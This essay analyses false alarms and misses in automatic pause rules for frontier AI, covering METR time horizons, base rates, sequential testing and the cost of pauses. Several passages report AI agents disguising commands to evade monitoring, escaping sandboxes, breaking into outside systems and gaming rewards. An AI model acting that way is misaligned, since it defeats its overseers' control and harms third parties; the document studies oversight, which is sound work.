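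The intervals don't cover every source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, it uses researchers' guesses, and it estimates that 80% of those come within a factor of four. It tentatively concludes that correcting for these errors could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. METR also found a mistake in its calculations that had raised recent results by up to 25%.

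*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the intervals around METR's time horizons widen by only 14% when they include the uncertainty in human times. But if the humans METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also bases human times on successful attempts alone. Counting the failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lower them.

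The choice of curve can also lower a model's score when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR edited the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes and refitted the curve, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Under a hard trigger at ten hours, a few failures on easy tasks could therefore cause a pause. A January note by METR (2026) describes a similar problem with the 80% horizon, which can fall when a model gets better at harder tasks.

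The same error in measured skill also shifts a time horizon more on some parts of the scale than on others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises evenly with length. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A threshold is badly placed where difficulty hardly changes with length, because a small error in measured skill there becomes a large error in the horizon.

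### A proposal to halt at two months

One published proposal would halt development when an independent body measures METR's 50% time horizon at more than two months. It is a response to OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which it criticises as impossible to measure. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly two months to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. According to the proposal, the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but having a concrete commitment is valuable.

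Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. From May, METR's chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and none of the tasks behind it was longer than 30 hours. A reading of two months would have been almost entirely extrapolation. In November, METR published a new version of the chart. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which makes the proposal more practical. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the update, warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

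If METR could measure two-month horizons as precisely as it measured most models in the January set, to within about a factor of two either way, the trigger would be in doubt for any model with a true horizon between one and four months. If the measurement were as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6, this range would run from a little under one month to about eleven months. A systematic error in the human task times could shift either range by another factor of 2.3.

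These ranges are wide, but they cover a fairly short period because AI is improving so fast. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the proposal assumes, a reading of twice the true value would stop development three and a half months early, and a reading of half the true value would stop it that much late. The range from one month to four covers seven months of progress, and the wider range covers about a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) makes a similar argument about forecasts, which would change by only a few years even if all the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten.

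Proxy error may be a larger problem than imprecision, since real work is messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google report for their own work. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

Developers could instead base a threshold on how much AI is speeding up AI research, but this is also hard to measure. Anthropic has used a twofold speed-up as a threshold, while one of OpenAI's criteria for the Critical level is a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate from early November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (confidence interval 1.3 to 3) as they had between March 2024 and October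 2025. If the measures are comparable, this estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the speed-up had passed twofold, but it was clearly below fivefold.

Adding test tasks would narrow that interval only slightly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic shared had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

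### Whether noise causes more false alarms or misses

Premise 1 is true for models near a threshold. Chance can push their scores up or down, and METR's confidence intervals are wide even though METR tests far more carefully than a routine check during training could. But the premise doesn't by itself show that false alarms will outnumber misses. Lenient graders, cheating and leaked tasks raise scores, while poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance lower them. Nobody has measured all of these effects on a single dangerous-capability test, so their net effect is unknown.

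Errors that raise scores are usually easier to find than errors that lower them. If a model appears to have solved 61 hacking tasks, engineers can read the 61 records, discard the cases of cheating and run the attacks again. They can also write new tasks to check for leaks, as OpenAI did with Astra. A real success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes. Failures are much harder to interpret, and even repeated ones don't prove that the model can't do the task, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, a better tool or fewer refusals.

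Developers' incentives make this difference larger. A company that has just had to stop training has a strong reason to look for mistakes that raised the score, while one whose model scored 47% has little reason to spend two more weeks on better prompts. Companies will therefore tend to discover false alarms, but misses will tend to stay hidden until someone misuses the model or an outside tester gets better performance from it.

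Critics of hard triggers can correctly reply that the pause starts before anyone reads the records, so training stops even if engineers find the next day that the model cheated. The harm then depends on how quickly the developer can check the result and whether the rule lets it restart training.

The risk of missing a dangerous model also leads to false alarms, because a developer that distrusts its own elicitation should set the threshold lower. In the 100-task example, the badly prompted dangerous model reaches a threshold of 50% only 29% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 45% would catch it about two-thirds of the time, but would also raise the false alarm rate for the well-prompted safe model from 18% to 54%.

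## How rare dangers and repeated tests multiply false alarms

Most of a test's alarms can be false even if the test rarely makes mistakes. If few models are dangerous, the safe models that set off the alarm by mistake can easily outnumber the dangerous ones. And if the developer tests every month, a safe model gets many chances to set off the alarm. Premise 2 of the argument against automatic pauses relies on both effects.

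### Precision when dangers are rare

Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so the base rate is 2%. Their test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. That makes 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so the precision is 18/67, or about 27%. Nearly three-quarters of the pauses would be spurious, even though the test classifies about 95% of the models correctly.

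Bayes' rule gives the precision for any base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Here bs is the share of all models that are dangerous and set off the alarm, and (1 − b)f is the share that are safe and set it off. In the example these are 0.018 and 0.049.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 49. With this test, true alarms outnumber false ones only if more than one model in 19 is dangerous.

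| Base rate | Precision if 5% of safe models set off the alarm | Precision if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

Catching more of the dangerous models hardly changes the precision. At a base rate of 2%, catching all of them would raise precision from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 65%.

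Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In his example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If the software caught all 20 but also flagged one harmless record in 100,000, only two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it flagged one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% would be true. Axelsson doubted that real software could reach the lower false-alarm rate while still catching most intrusions, and admitted that the probabilities were assumptions.

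Low precision does not justify ignoring alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but that a detector is useless if nobody acts on its signals. It proposes rules that include a waiting time before responding.

Companies that monitor their own AI agents face a problem much like Axelsson's. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was using one of its most capable models to check 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, and that people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet, but it had detected no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

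As far as OpenAI could tell, then, any sabotage alerts the monitor may have raised were false. The same monitor could still be right most of the time about lesser rule-breaking, which is more common. A company's agents might run a million sessions a month, with sabotage in one session. A monitor that always catches sabotage but wrongly flags one harmless session in 100,000 would then raise about ten false alarms for each true one. The company could tolerate these false alarms if each one stopped only the flagged session, but not if each one stopped all training.

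Capability thresholds differ because developers apply them to a few models a year, not to millions of sessions. Those models are usually the most capable so far rather than a random sample, and developers test them most closely when their predecessors came near the threshold. For a model like Astra, whose alarm proved true, a base rate of 20% or 50% is more plausible than 2%. At either of those rates, most alarms from the test in the example would be true.

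Nobody knows the base rate for any dangerous capability, because too few models have come near a threshold and some of those cases remain unresolved. But the first half of premise 2, that real dangers are rare, is much stronger for round-the-clock monitoring than for tests of a new frontier model. It is also stronger for a threshold set far above what current models can do.

### More tests, more false alarms

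Now consider a developer that tracks twelve risk indicators and tests each one monthly, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A safe model has a 99% chance of getting through one test without a false alarm. If the tests are independent, its chance of getting through k of them is 0.99<sup>k</sup>. In general, with a false-positive rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>

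Twelve indicators tested monthly make 144 tests a year. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 76%. If every alarm triggered an automatic pause, a developer whose models were perfectly safe would still pause needlessly in about three years out of four. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would almost certainly do so every year.

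Repeated tests are rarely independent in practice. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the effect on a monitor that checks an AI agent each time it is about to act. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless steps. In sessions where the agent did nothing wrong, the monitor typically checked 23 steps. If those checks were independent, about 69% of these sessions would have at least one flag. Only 59% did, because the flags clustered in the same sessions.

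The effect can be much larger. If the twelve indicators always gave the same result in a given month, the developer would in effect run twelve tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be 11%. If each month's result also matched the previous month's, the chance would be 1%. Correlation bunches false readings together, and twelve alarms on the same day cause only one pause. The average number of false readings is still 1.4 a year in all three cases.

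Indicators often share a cause of error, such as the software that connects the model to its tools, so the true figure for twelve indicators is probably well below 76%. But a shared error is also likely to persist. A lenient grader that sets off the alarm in March will probably do so again in April, so the developer would have one long spurious pause where it might have had several short ones.

Another kind of correlation arises when a developer keeps adding results to the same total. Suppose engineers let one model attempt hacking tasks all week and check the running score every evening. Each check includes all the earlier results, so Tuesday's score tends to be close to Monday's. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often such repeated checks produce false alarms. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, a test with a 5% false-positive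 rate per check has a 14.2% chance of at least one false alarm after five equally spaced checks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Independent tests would give 23% after five and over 99% after 100.

The increase is slower than for independent tests, but it never stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an uncorrected test forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

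### Corrections and what they cost

Statisticians have several ways to limit false alarms when they test repeatedly. All of them require stronger evidence before the alarm goes off, so they miss more real dangers, catch them later or need more test tasks.

Suppose a safe model solves 50% of hacking tasks on average and a dangerous one solves 65%. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 62 solved tasks, which the dangerous model fails to reach about a quarter of the time.

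With a **Bonferroni correction**, the developer divides the false-positive rate it will accept for the whole year by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 144 tests below 5%, each test may have a false-positive rate of only 0.035%. This works whether or not the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary if they are. In the example, the threshold rises to about 67 of the 100 tasks, and the test now misses the dangerous model roughly two-thirds of the time. Using about 185 tasks would bring the miss rate back down to a quarter.

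Raghav's monitor similarly missed more leaks when its threshold was made stricter to reduce false alarms. At the original threshold, it caught 82% of the steps in which an agent gave away a secret. At a threshold strict enough that only about one harmless session in 20 had a flag, it caught 21%. Raghav also had to set the strict threshold using sessions the monitor hadn't been trained on. When Raghav used the training sessions, the monitor flagged 29% of harmless sessions instead of 5%.

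**Group-sequential boundaries** correct for analysing a trial's data several times as results come in, which medical researchers often plan to do. Because the analyses share data, they need a smaller correction than Bonferroni's. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes his example of ten analyses of growing data. Without correction, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brought the overall rate back to 5%, whereas Bonferroni's correction would have required 0.5%.

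The significance level can vary from one analysis to the next. The table shows how many standard errors from "no effect" a result must be at each of three analyses, for an overall false alarm rate of 5%. The Bonferroni row comes from dividing 5% by three, and the other figures come from *Sequential Analysis*.

| Method | First analysis | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
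| Bonferroni | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Pocock | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 3.47 | 2.45 | 2.00 |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but needs more data if the trial runs to the end. In the textbook's example, a trial with a single analysis needs 172 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With two analyses, Pocock's method needs up to 190 and the O'Brien–Fleming method up to 172. If the effect is real, Pocock's method averages only 132 because it usually stops halfway, while O'Brien–Fleming averages 149. If there is no effect, Pocock's method averages 186, so a developer using it would test safe models slightly more but get quicker alarms about dangerous ones.

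Alpha spending removes the need to set the dates of the analyses in advance. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that the method divides the total false-positive rate among the analyses according to how much of the data has arrived at each one. However, the results so far must not influence when the next analysis happens. AI developers would find that condition hard to meet, because they have good reason to test more often when a score worries them.

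Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for the American war effort and published it in 1945. It has no fixed number of tasks. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and, after every task, multiplies it by the probability of the result under "dangerous" divided by its probability under "safe". In the example, a solved task multiplies the ratio by 0.65/0.50 = 1.3, and a failed one by 0.35/0.50 = 0.7.

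For a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the tester stops and raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.01 = 90, or stops and declares the model safe when it falls to 0.10/0.99 (about 0.1). Eighteen solved tasks in a row trigger an alarm, and seven failures in a row clear the model. On average, the test takes about 85 tasks for the dangerous model and 50 for the safe one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 140.

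The drawback is that the tester has to specify in advance how well a dangerous model would perform. A model that solves 55% of the tasks is more capable than the safe one, but its ratio tends to fall, so the test will usually classify it as safe. If the developer considers 55% dangerous, it has chosen the wrong comparison. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, report that the same problem in vaccine monitoring can delay or prevent a warning. Researchers in that field now often use a version called MaxSPRT, which compares "no added risk" with whichever higher risk fits the data best. This flexibility requires a higher alarm threshold.

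**Anytime-valid tests** let a developer check the results as often and for as long as it likes, and stop for any reason. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) defines such a test as one where, if nothing is wrong, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, even with unlimited data.

Zhou and colleagues explain these tests as a series of bets. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the model is safe. In the hacking example, the stake grows by 30% after each solved task and shrinks by 30% after each failure. If the model is safe, it solves half the tasks, so the tester shouldn't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches $100 is then at most 1%. In general, setting the alarm to go off when the stake reaches 1/α dollars keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α.

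In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the idea on AI models that grade other models' answers. Many companies use such graders, and an unannounced update to one can look like a change in the model under test. Li had the grader repeatedly re-mark 200 answers that people had already marked, and looked for changes in the gap between its marks and theirs. A common approach, which tests the most recent marks at the 5% level every time a new one arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. The anytime-valid test raised a false alarm in 3% of runs.

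It detected real changes only after a delay, though. In the first dataset, the median delay was 120 items after a large change in the grader and 498 after a subtle one. With only 50 pre-marked answers, checked a quarter as often, it detected the subtle change in 4 of 60 runs. A guarantee against false alarms is of little use by itself, since a test that never raises an alarm would meet it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) likewise requires an alarm to sound quickly when a deployed model's performance has worsened.

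These methods are new to AI oversight. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) noted in April that nobody had applied them to the evidence used in governance. A month later, Zhou and colleagues published a version for auditing AI systems. It could sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

Factories use control charts to track quality, plotting a measurement over time and investigating when it leaves a normal range. The people who design these charts accept some false alarms and choose the average time between them. Twelve independent indicators, each tested monthly with a false-positive rate of 1%, give an 11% chance of a false alarm each month, or about nine months between false alarms on average. To extend that to ten years, the developer would have to lower the rate for each test to about 0.07%. It would then take two or three monthly tests on average,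 instead of one or two, to catch the dangerous model in the 100-task example.

Some charts add up small deviations to detect a gradual change. Li tried a detector of this type, setting its limits using 60 runs in which nothing had changed. It kept false alarms to 8% on one dataset and 3% on the other, but detected the subtle change in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

For a hard trigger, the average time between false alarms is probably the most useful figure to publish. A company that intends to test models for decades can say whether to expect a spurious pause every year or every ten years, though it can't promise never to have one. Its critics could then compare that figure with the number of pauses that occur.

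### Nine spurious signals out of ten

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American programme that looks for side effects in medical records, has used sequential tests for two decades. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of this monitoring. The programme covered 9.2 million people a year and monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven possible side effects chosen in advance. It updated its data weekly and recorded a signal when a test statistic crossed a threshold.

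Investigators found that nine of the ten signals were spurious, and the tenth led to a change in national vaccination policy. Gandhi and colleagues, who work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, describe an early success of this kind, in which the programme detected more seizures in young children after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and doctors went back to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

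Chance was only one of the causes of false alarms that Yih and colleagues list, so a precision of 10% does not show that the corrections for repeated testing failed. Others were poor estimates of how common an illness had been before the vaccine, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups and mistakes in the records. A sequential test limits false alarms only if its assumptions about the normal situation are correct. If the expected number of cases is set too low, more data will strengthen the false signal, just as extra tasks do on a hacking test with a lenient grader.

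The programme later corrected some of these causes, though Yih and colleagues consider others unavoidable in any system of this kind. The same type of test can do well under better conditions. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on the records of about eight million people. The test detected the known side effects of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls.

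Critics of hard triggers can use the vaccine record as evidence that premise 2 holds in practice. If every signal had automatically suspended a vaccine, nine of the ten suspensions would have been spurious. The programme avoided this because a signal only started an investigation. *Rethinking Evidence Generation for Vaccine Safety in Pregnancy* similarly advises researchers to respond to a sequential alert by checking records and running further studies, rather than concluding that the vaccine caused harm.

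The comparison has limits. Each vaccine had already passed clinical trials, so health officials had strong prior evidence that it was safe, and true signals were bound to be rare. A new frontier model has no such record. The vaccine programme could also wait for better data. Some of its studies delayed analysis by 12 weeks so that the medical records would be nearly complete. AI companies now take about that long to develop a new model version.

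### When the danger grows during testing

All the false-alarm rates above assume that the model stays safe while the developer tests it. Unlike a vaccine, a model in training becomes more capable over time, so a year of monthly tests may begin with a safe model and end with a dangerous one.

The base rate rises as models approach the threshold, which weakens premise 2. With the test from the earlier example, an alarm's precision rises from 27% in January, when 2% of comparable models are dangerous, to 95% in December, when half of them are. Some of the remaining false alarms will be early warnings of dangers that later appear.

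It doesn't remove the problem, however. Suppose the model becomes dangerous after six months. The twelve indicators will have gone through 72 tests by then, and if these are independent, the chance of a false alarm before the danger exists is about 52%. The base rate may also fall after models pass a threshold. The developer may set a new, higher one, as Anthropic did when it split its old weapons threshold into CB-1 and CB-2, and the next danger may again be far away.

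Growing capability also causes trouble for tests that accumulate evidence, because a long record of safe results delays the alarm when a model becomes dangerous. In the betting example, a safe model will usually shrink the tester's stake. After 200 tasks, one dollar will typically have become less than a hundredth of a cent. If training then makes the model dangerous, the stake will take about 300 tasks to grow from there to $100. A tester who started afresh with one dollar would need about 100.

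One solution is never to let the stake fall below one dollar. The test then works like a control chart and will catch the newly dangerous model after fewer than 100 tasks on average. But it loses its lifetime guarantee, so false alarms will recur, in this example after an average of more than 2,000 tasks on safe models. Another solution is to start a new test for every version of the model. But each new test has its own chance of a false alarm, so a developer that tests 20 versions must correct for 20 tests.

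### Retesting until a model passes

When a model sets off an alarm, the developer will want to test it again. If the first result was an accident, a second test will probably show that. But if the rule ends the pause as soon as the model passes any one test, a single accidental pass is enough to end the pause for a dangerous model.

The table uses the test from the start of this section, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. It assumes that the results are independent.

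| Attempts allowed | Dangerous models that pass at least once | Safe models that never pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 41% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | under 0.001% |

A single retest is worthwhile if false alarms are the main worry. With a base rate of 2%, it raises precision from 27% to 87% but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models missed. Further retests barely help safe models, since nearly all of them have already passed, but each one lets more dangerous models through.

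Real retests are usually correlated, because a model that can reliably carry out an attack will do so again, and this slows the growth in misses. But engineers rarely repeat a test exactly. They may remove tasks that look faulty, tighten the grader or change the instructions. Even if each change is reasonable, engineers who make changes only after a failed test and stop when the model passes will tend to keep the version that is easiest for the model to pass.

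The same statistical methods can prevent this if the developer applies them in reverse. The developer would assume the model is dangerous, limit the total chance of wrongly clearing it, and divide that chance among all the attempts. To keep the total at 10% over five attempts, the developer would allow each attempt a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A comparable method in clinical trials spreads the risk of overlooking a real effect over the planned analyses. The drawback is that safe models would need a lower score or a longer test to end the pause.

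Even then, as Zhou and colleagues stress, passing a targeted audit does not prove that a system has no weakness. That conclusion holds only if the auditors' search would eventually find any serious weakness. Repeating the same 100 hacking tasks won't reveal a dangerous ability that those tasks don't test. A developer that wants to clear a model after an alarm would learn more from new tasks, and should count the failed attempts along with the successful one.

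## What a pause costs and when a false one is worth bearing

Premise 3 of the argument against automatic pauses is that each pause is costly. How costly a pause is depends mostly on how much work stops and for how long. A false alarm that holds one job for half an hour does little harm, but if a false alarm stops all training for weeks, even one a year may be too many.

### Where the costs come from

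Suppose a company's training computers cost $5 million a day whether or not it uses them, and the company takes 12 weeks to develop a new model version. The table compares three pauses at this company. The figures are illustrative and assume that the affected machines sit idle.

| | One job, on 1% of the machines, stops for an hour | One kind of training, on half the machines, stops for two weeks | All training, testing and internal use stops for a month |
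|---|---|---|---|
| **Idle computers** | $2,000 | $35 million | $150 million |
| **Next release** | On time | Up to two weeks late | A month late or more |
| **Ground lost to rivals** | None | Up to a sixth of a development cycle | About a third of a cycle |
| **Safety research** | Continues | Continues on existing models | Stops for the newest models |
| **Customers** | Notice nothing | Wait longer for the next model | Wait longer still, and lose current models if the pause covers them |

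A company can reduce the first cost by giving the machines other work, such as answering customers' requests. Staff also have other work for a day or two, but less after several weeks. The company keeps the training it has already done, because it can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If it no longer trusts the latest checkpoint, it has to go back to an earlier one and repeat the training since then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards.

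Launch delays grow less evenly with the length of a pause. A one-day pause may not delay the launch at all if the company is still waiting for something else, such as safety test results. Once only the paused work is holding up the launch, each further day of pause delays it by a day.

Losing time to rivals matters more when a company's lead is small. A company three months ahead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead, but a company one week ahead can't. In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave.

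A pause harms safety research most when it covers tests as well as training. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its hacking tests, which show whether a model is dangerous. Such a pause can delay the evidence the company needs to end it. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first.

Customers lose service only if the pause covers released models. During OpenAI's first pause, work on its customer products continued, according to Fortune. But false alarms about single tasks can also affect customers. OpenAI warned that the monitoring on Astra would sometimes stop legitimate work by mistake. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a customer's own software sends to the model stops.

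### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer, and OpenAI did so again in September. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests | An agent reached the internet during training |
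| **Scope** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and hacking tests on unreleased models | All training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models |
| **Length** | Two weeks, but about a month for the largest run | Several weeks | Between 6 and 11 days |
| **Resumption** | By mid-August, with the largest run on 28 August | Mostly by 31 August | 1 October |
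| **Published cost** | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | None | None |

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running any research job that could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared the jobs one at a time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the two-week stop to training began in late July. When OpenAI disclosed the stop on 18 August, the largest planned training run was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

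OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That includes the engineering work as well as the pause. Experts estimated for Fortune that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. This is the only outside estimate, and it doesn't measure the cost of the pause either. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. This expense continues after the pause and would exist even if OpenAI had never paused, so it shouldn't be counted as a cost of pausing.

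Anthropic stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. At the end of August, some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

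Some of Anthropic's earlier safety measures may have disrupted more work than this pause did. In the spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. In April it also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Staff used the freeze to check the tasks and found problems in more than 10% of them.

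OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed 11 days after the incident. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, so the cost will probably recur.

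During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems. These findings would have been useful even if the alarm had been false. The net loss from a pause caused by a false alarm is therefore the lost work minus whatever the company gains by using the time well.

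Confirmed incidents prompted all three pauses, so the pauses provide some evidence of what pausing costs but none of how often noisy scores trigger false pauses. The closest case to a pause triggered by a score was OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra after its tests in early August, and that alarm proved true.

The pauses suggest that a frontier developer can survive a stop of a few weeks, since OpenAI still released Astra in September. A hard trigger might cost more than these pauses, in which managers at both companies chose what to stop and could spare their most urgent work. The companies might also exaggerate their costs to look serious about safety, or play them down to reassure investors. Nolan notes that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

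### The break-even probability

Whether a company should pause when an alarm goes off depends on the probability p that the danger is real, the loss F from pausing when the model is safe, and the loss M from continuing when it is dangerous.

Pausing is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Carrying on is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Pausing is the cheaper choice if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

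p > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. A pause over a real danger also costs money, so M must be the harm the pause would have prevented minus the cost of the pause.

In the earlier example, 2% of models are dangerous and about 27% of the test's alarms are true. Suppose F is $50 million, the cost of ten days of idle computers at the company above. If a miss would cost $5 billion, the break-even is 50/5,050, or about 1%. That is below 27%, so the company should pause. If a miss would cost only $100 million, the break-even is 50/150, or about 33%, which is above 27%, so the company should carry on. All these sums are illustrative.

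Adding up the costs over many models gives the same answer. Among 1,000 models, this test raises 49 false alarms and 18 true ones. At $50 million per false pause, pausing for every alarm wastes about $2.5 billion. Ignoring them all costs $90 billion if each miss costs $5 billion, but only $1.8 billion if each costs $100 million. Acting on the alarms is right whenever a miss costs more than 49/18, or about 2.7 times, as much as a false pause. The fact that nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false is therefore not enough to show that they should be ignored.

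Nobody can put an exact figure on M, but the decision often doesn't require one. If F is $50 million, the company should pause whenever M is above about $136 million.

A longer pause needs a more reliable alarm to justify it, as the break-even probabilities below show.

| Cost of a false pause | A miss costs $100 million | A miss costs $1 billion | A miss costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (one day idle) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
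| $50 million (ten days) | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| $150 million (thirty days) | 60% | 13% | 3% |

An alarm that is true 27% of the time justifies a pause in every case except the ten-day and thirty-day pauses over a $100 million danger. Even in those two cases, the company should pause for a day if its engineers can find out in that time whether the alarm is true.

When a miss would do enough harm, the company shouldn't wait for an alarm before pausing. At a break-even of 1%, a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous is too risky to continue with until someone has tested it. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.2%, since only 2 of the 933 unflagged models are dangerous, and work can continue. The test is then useful mainly for clearing safe models, and a false alarm leaves a safe model uncleared.

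The company and the public will often disagree about M. Suppose hackers use a model to shut down hospitals and cause $5 billion of damage. The company might lose $100 million in fines and lost business, while the hospitals, their patients and their insurers bear the rest. A company that counts only its own losses would carry on after an alarm that is 27% reliable, though the public would be much better off if the company paused.

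They may disagree about F too. A customer who moves to a rival is a loss to the company but much less of one to society, because the rival gains the business. Both differences lead a company to demand stronger evidence before pausing than the public would want. This supports taking the decision away from the company, as a hard trigger does, though the company may still have set the threshold.

### An alarm not worth acting on

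The same reasoning gives the highest false-positive rate at which it makes sense to act on a test's alarms. If b is the base rate and s the sensitivity, that rate is

f* = b/(1 − b) × s × M/F

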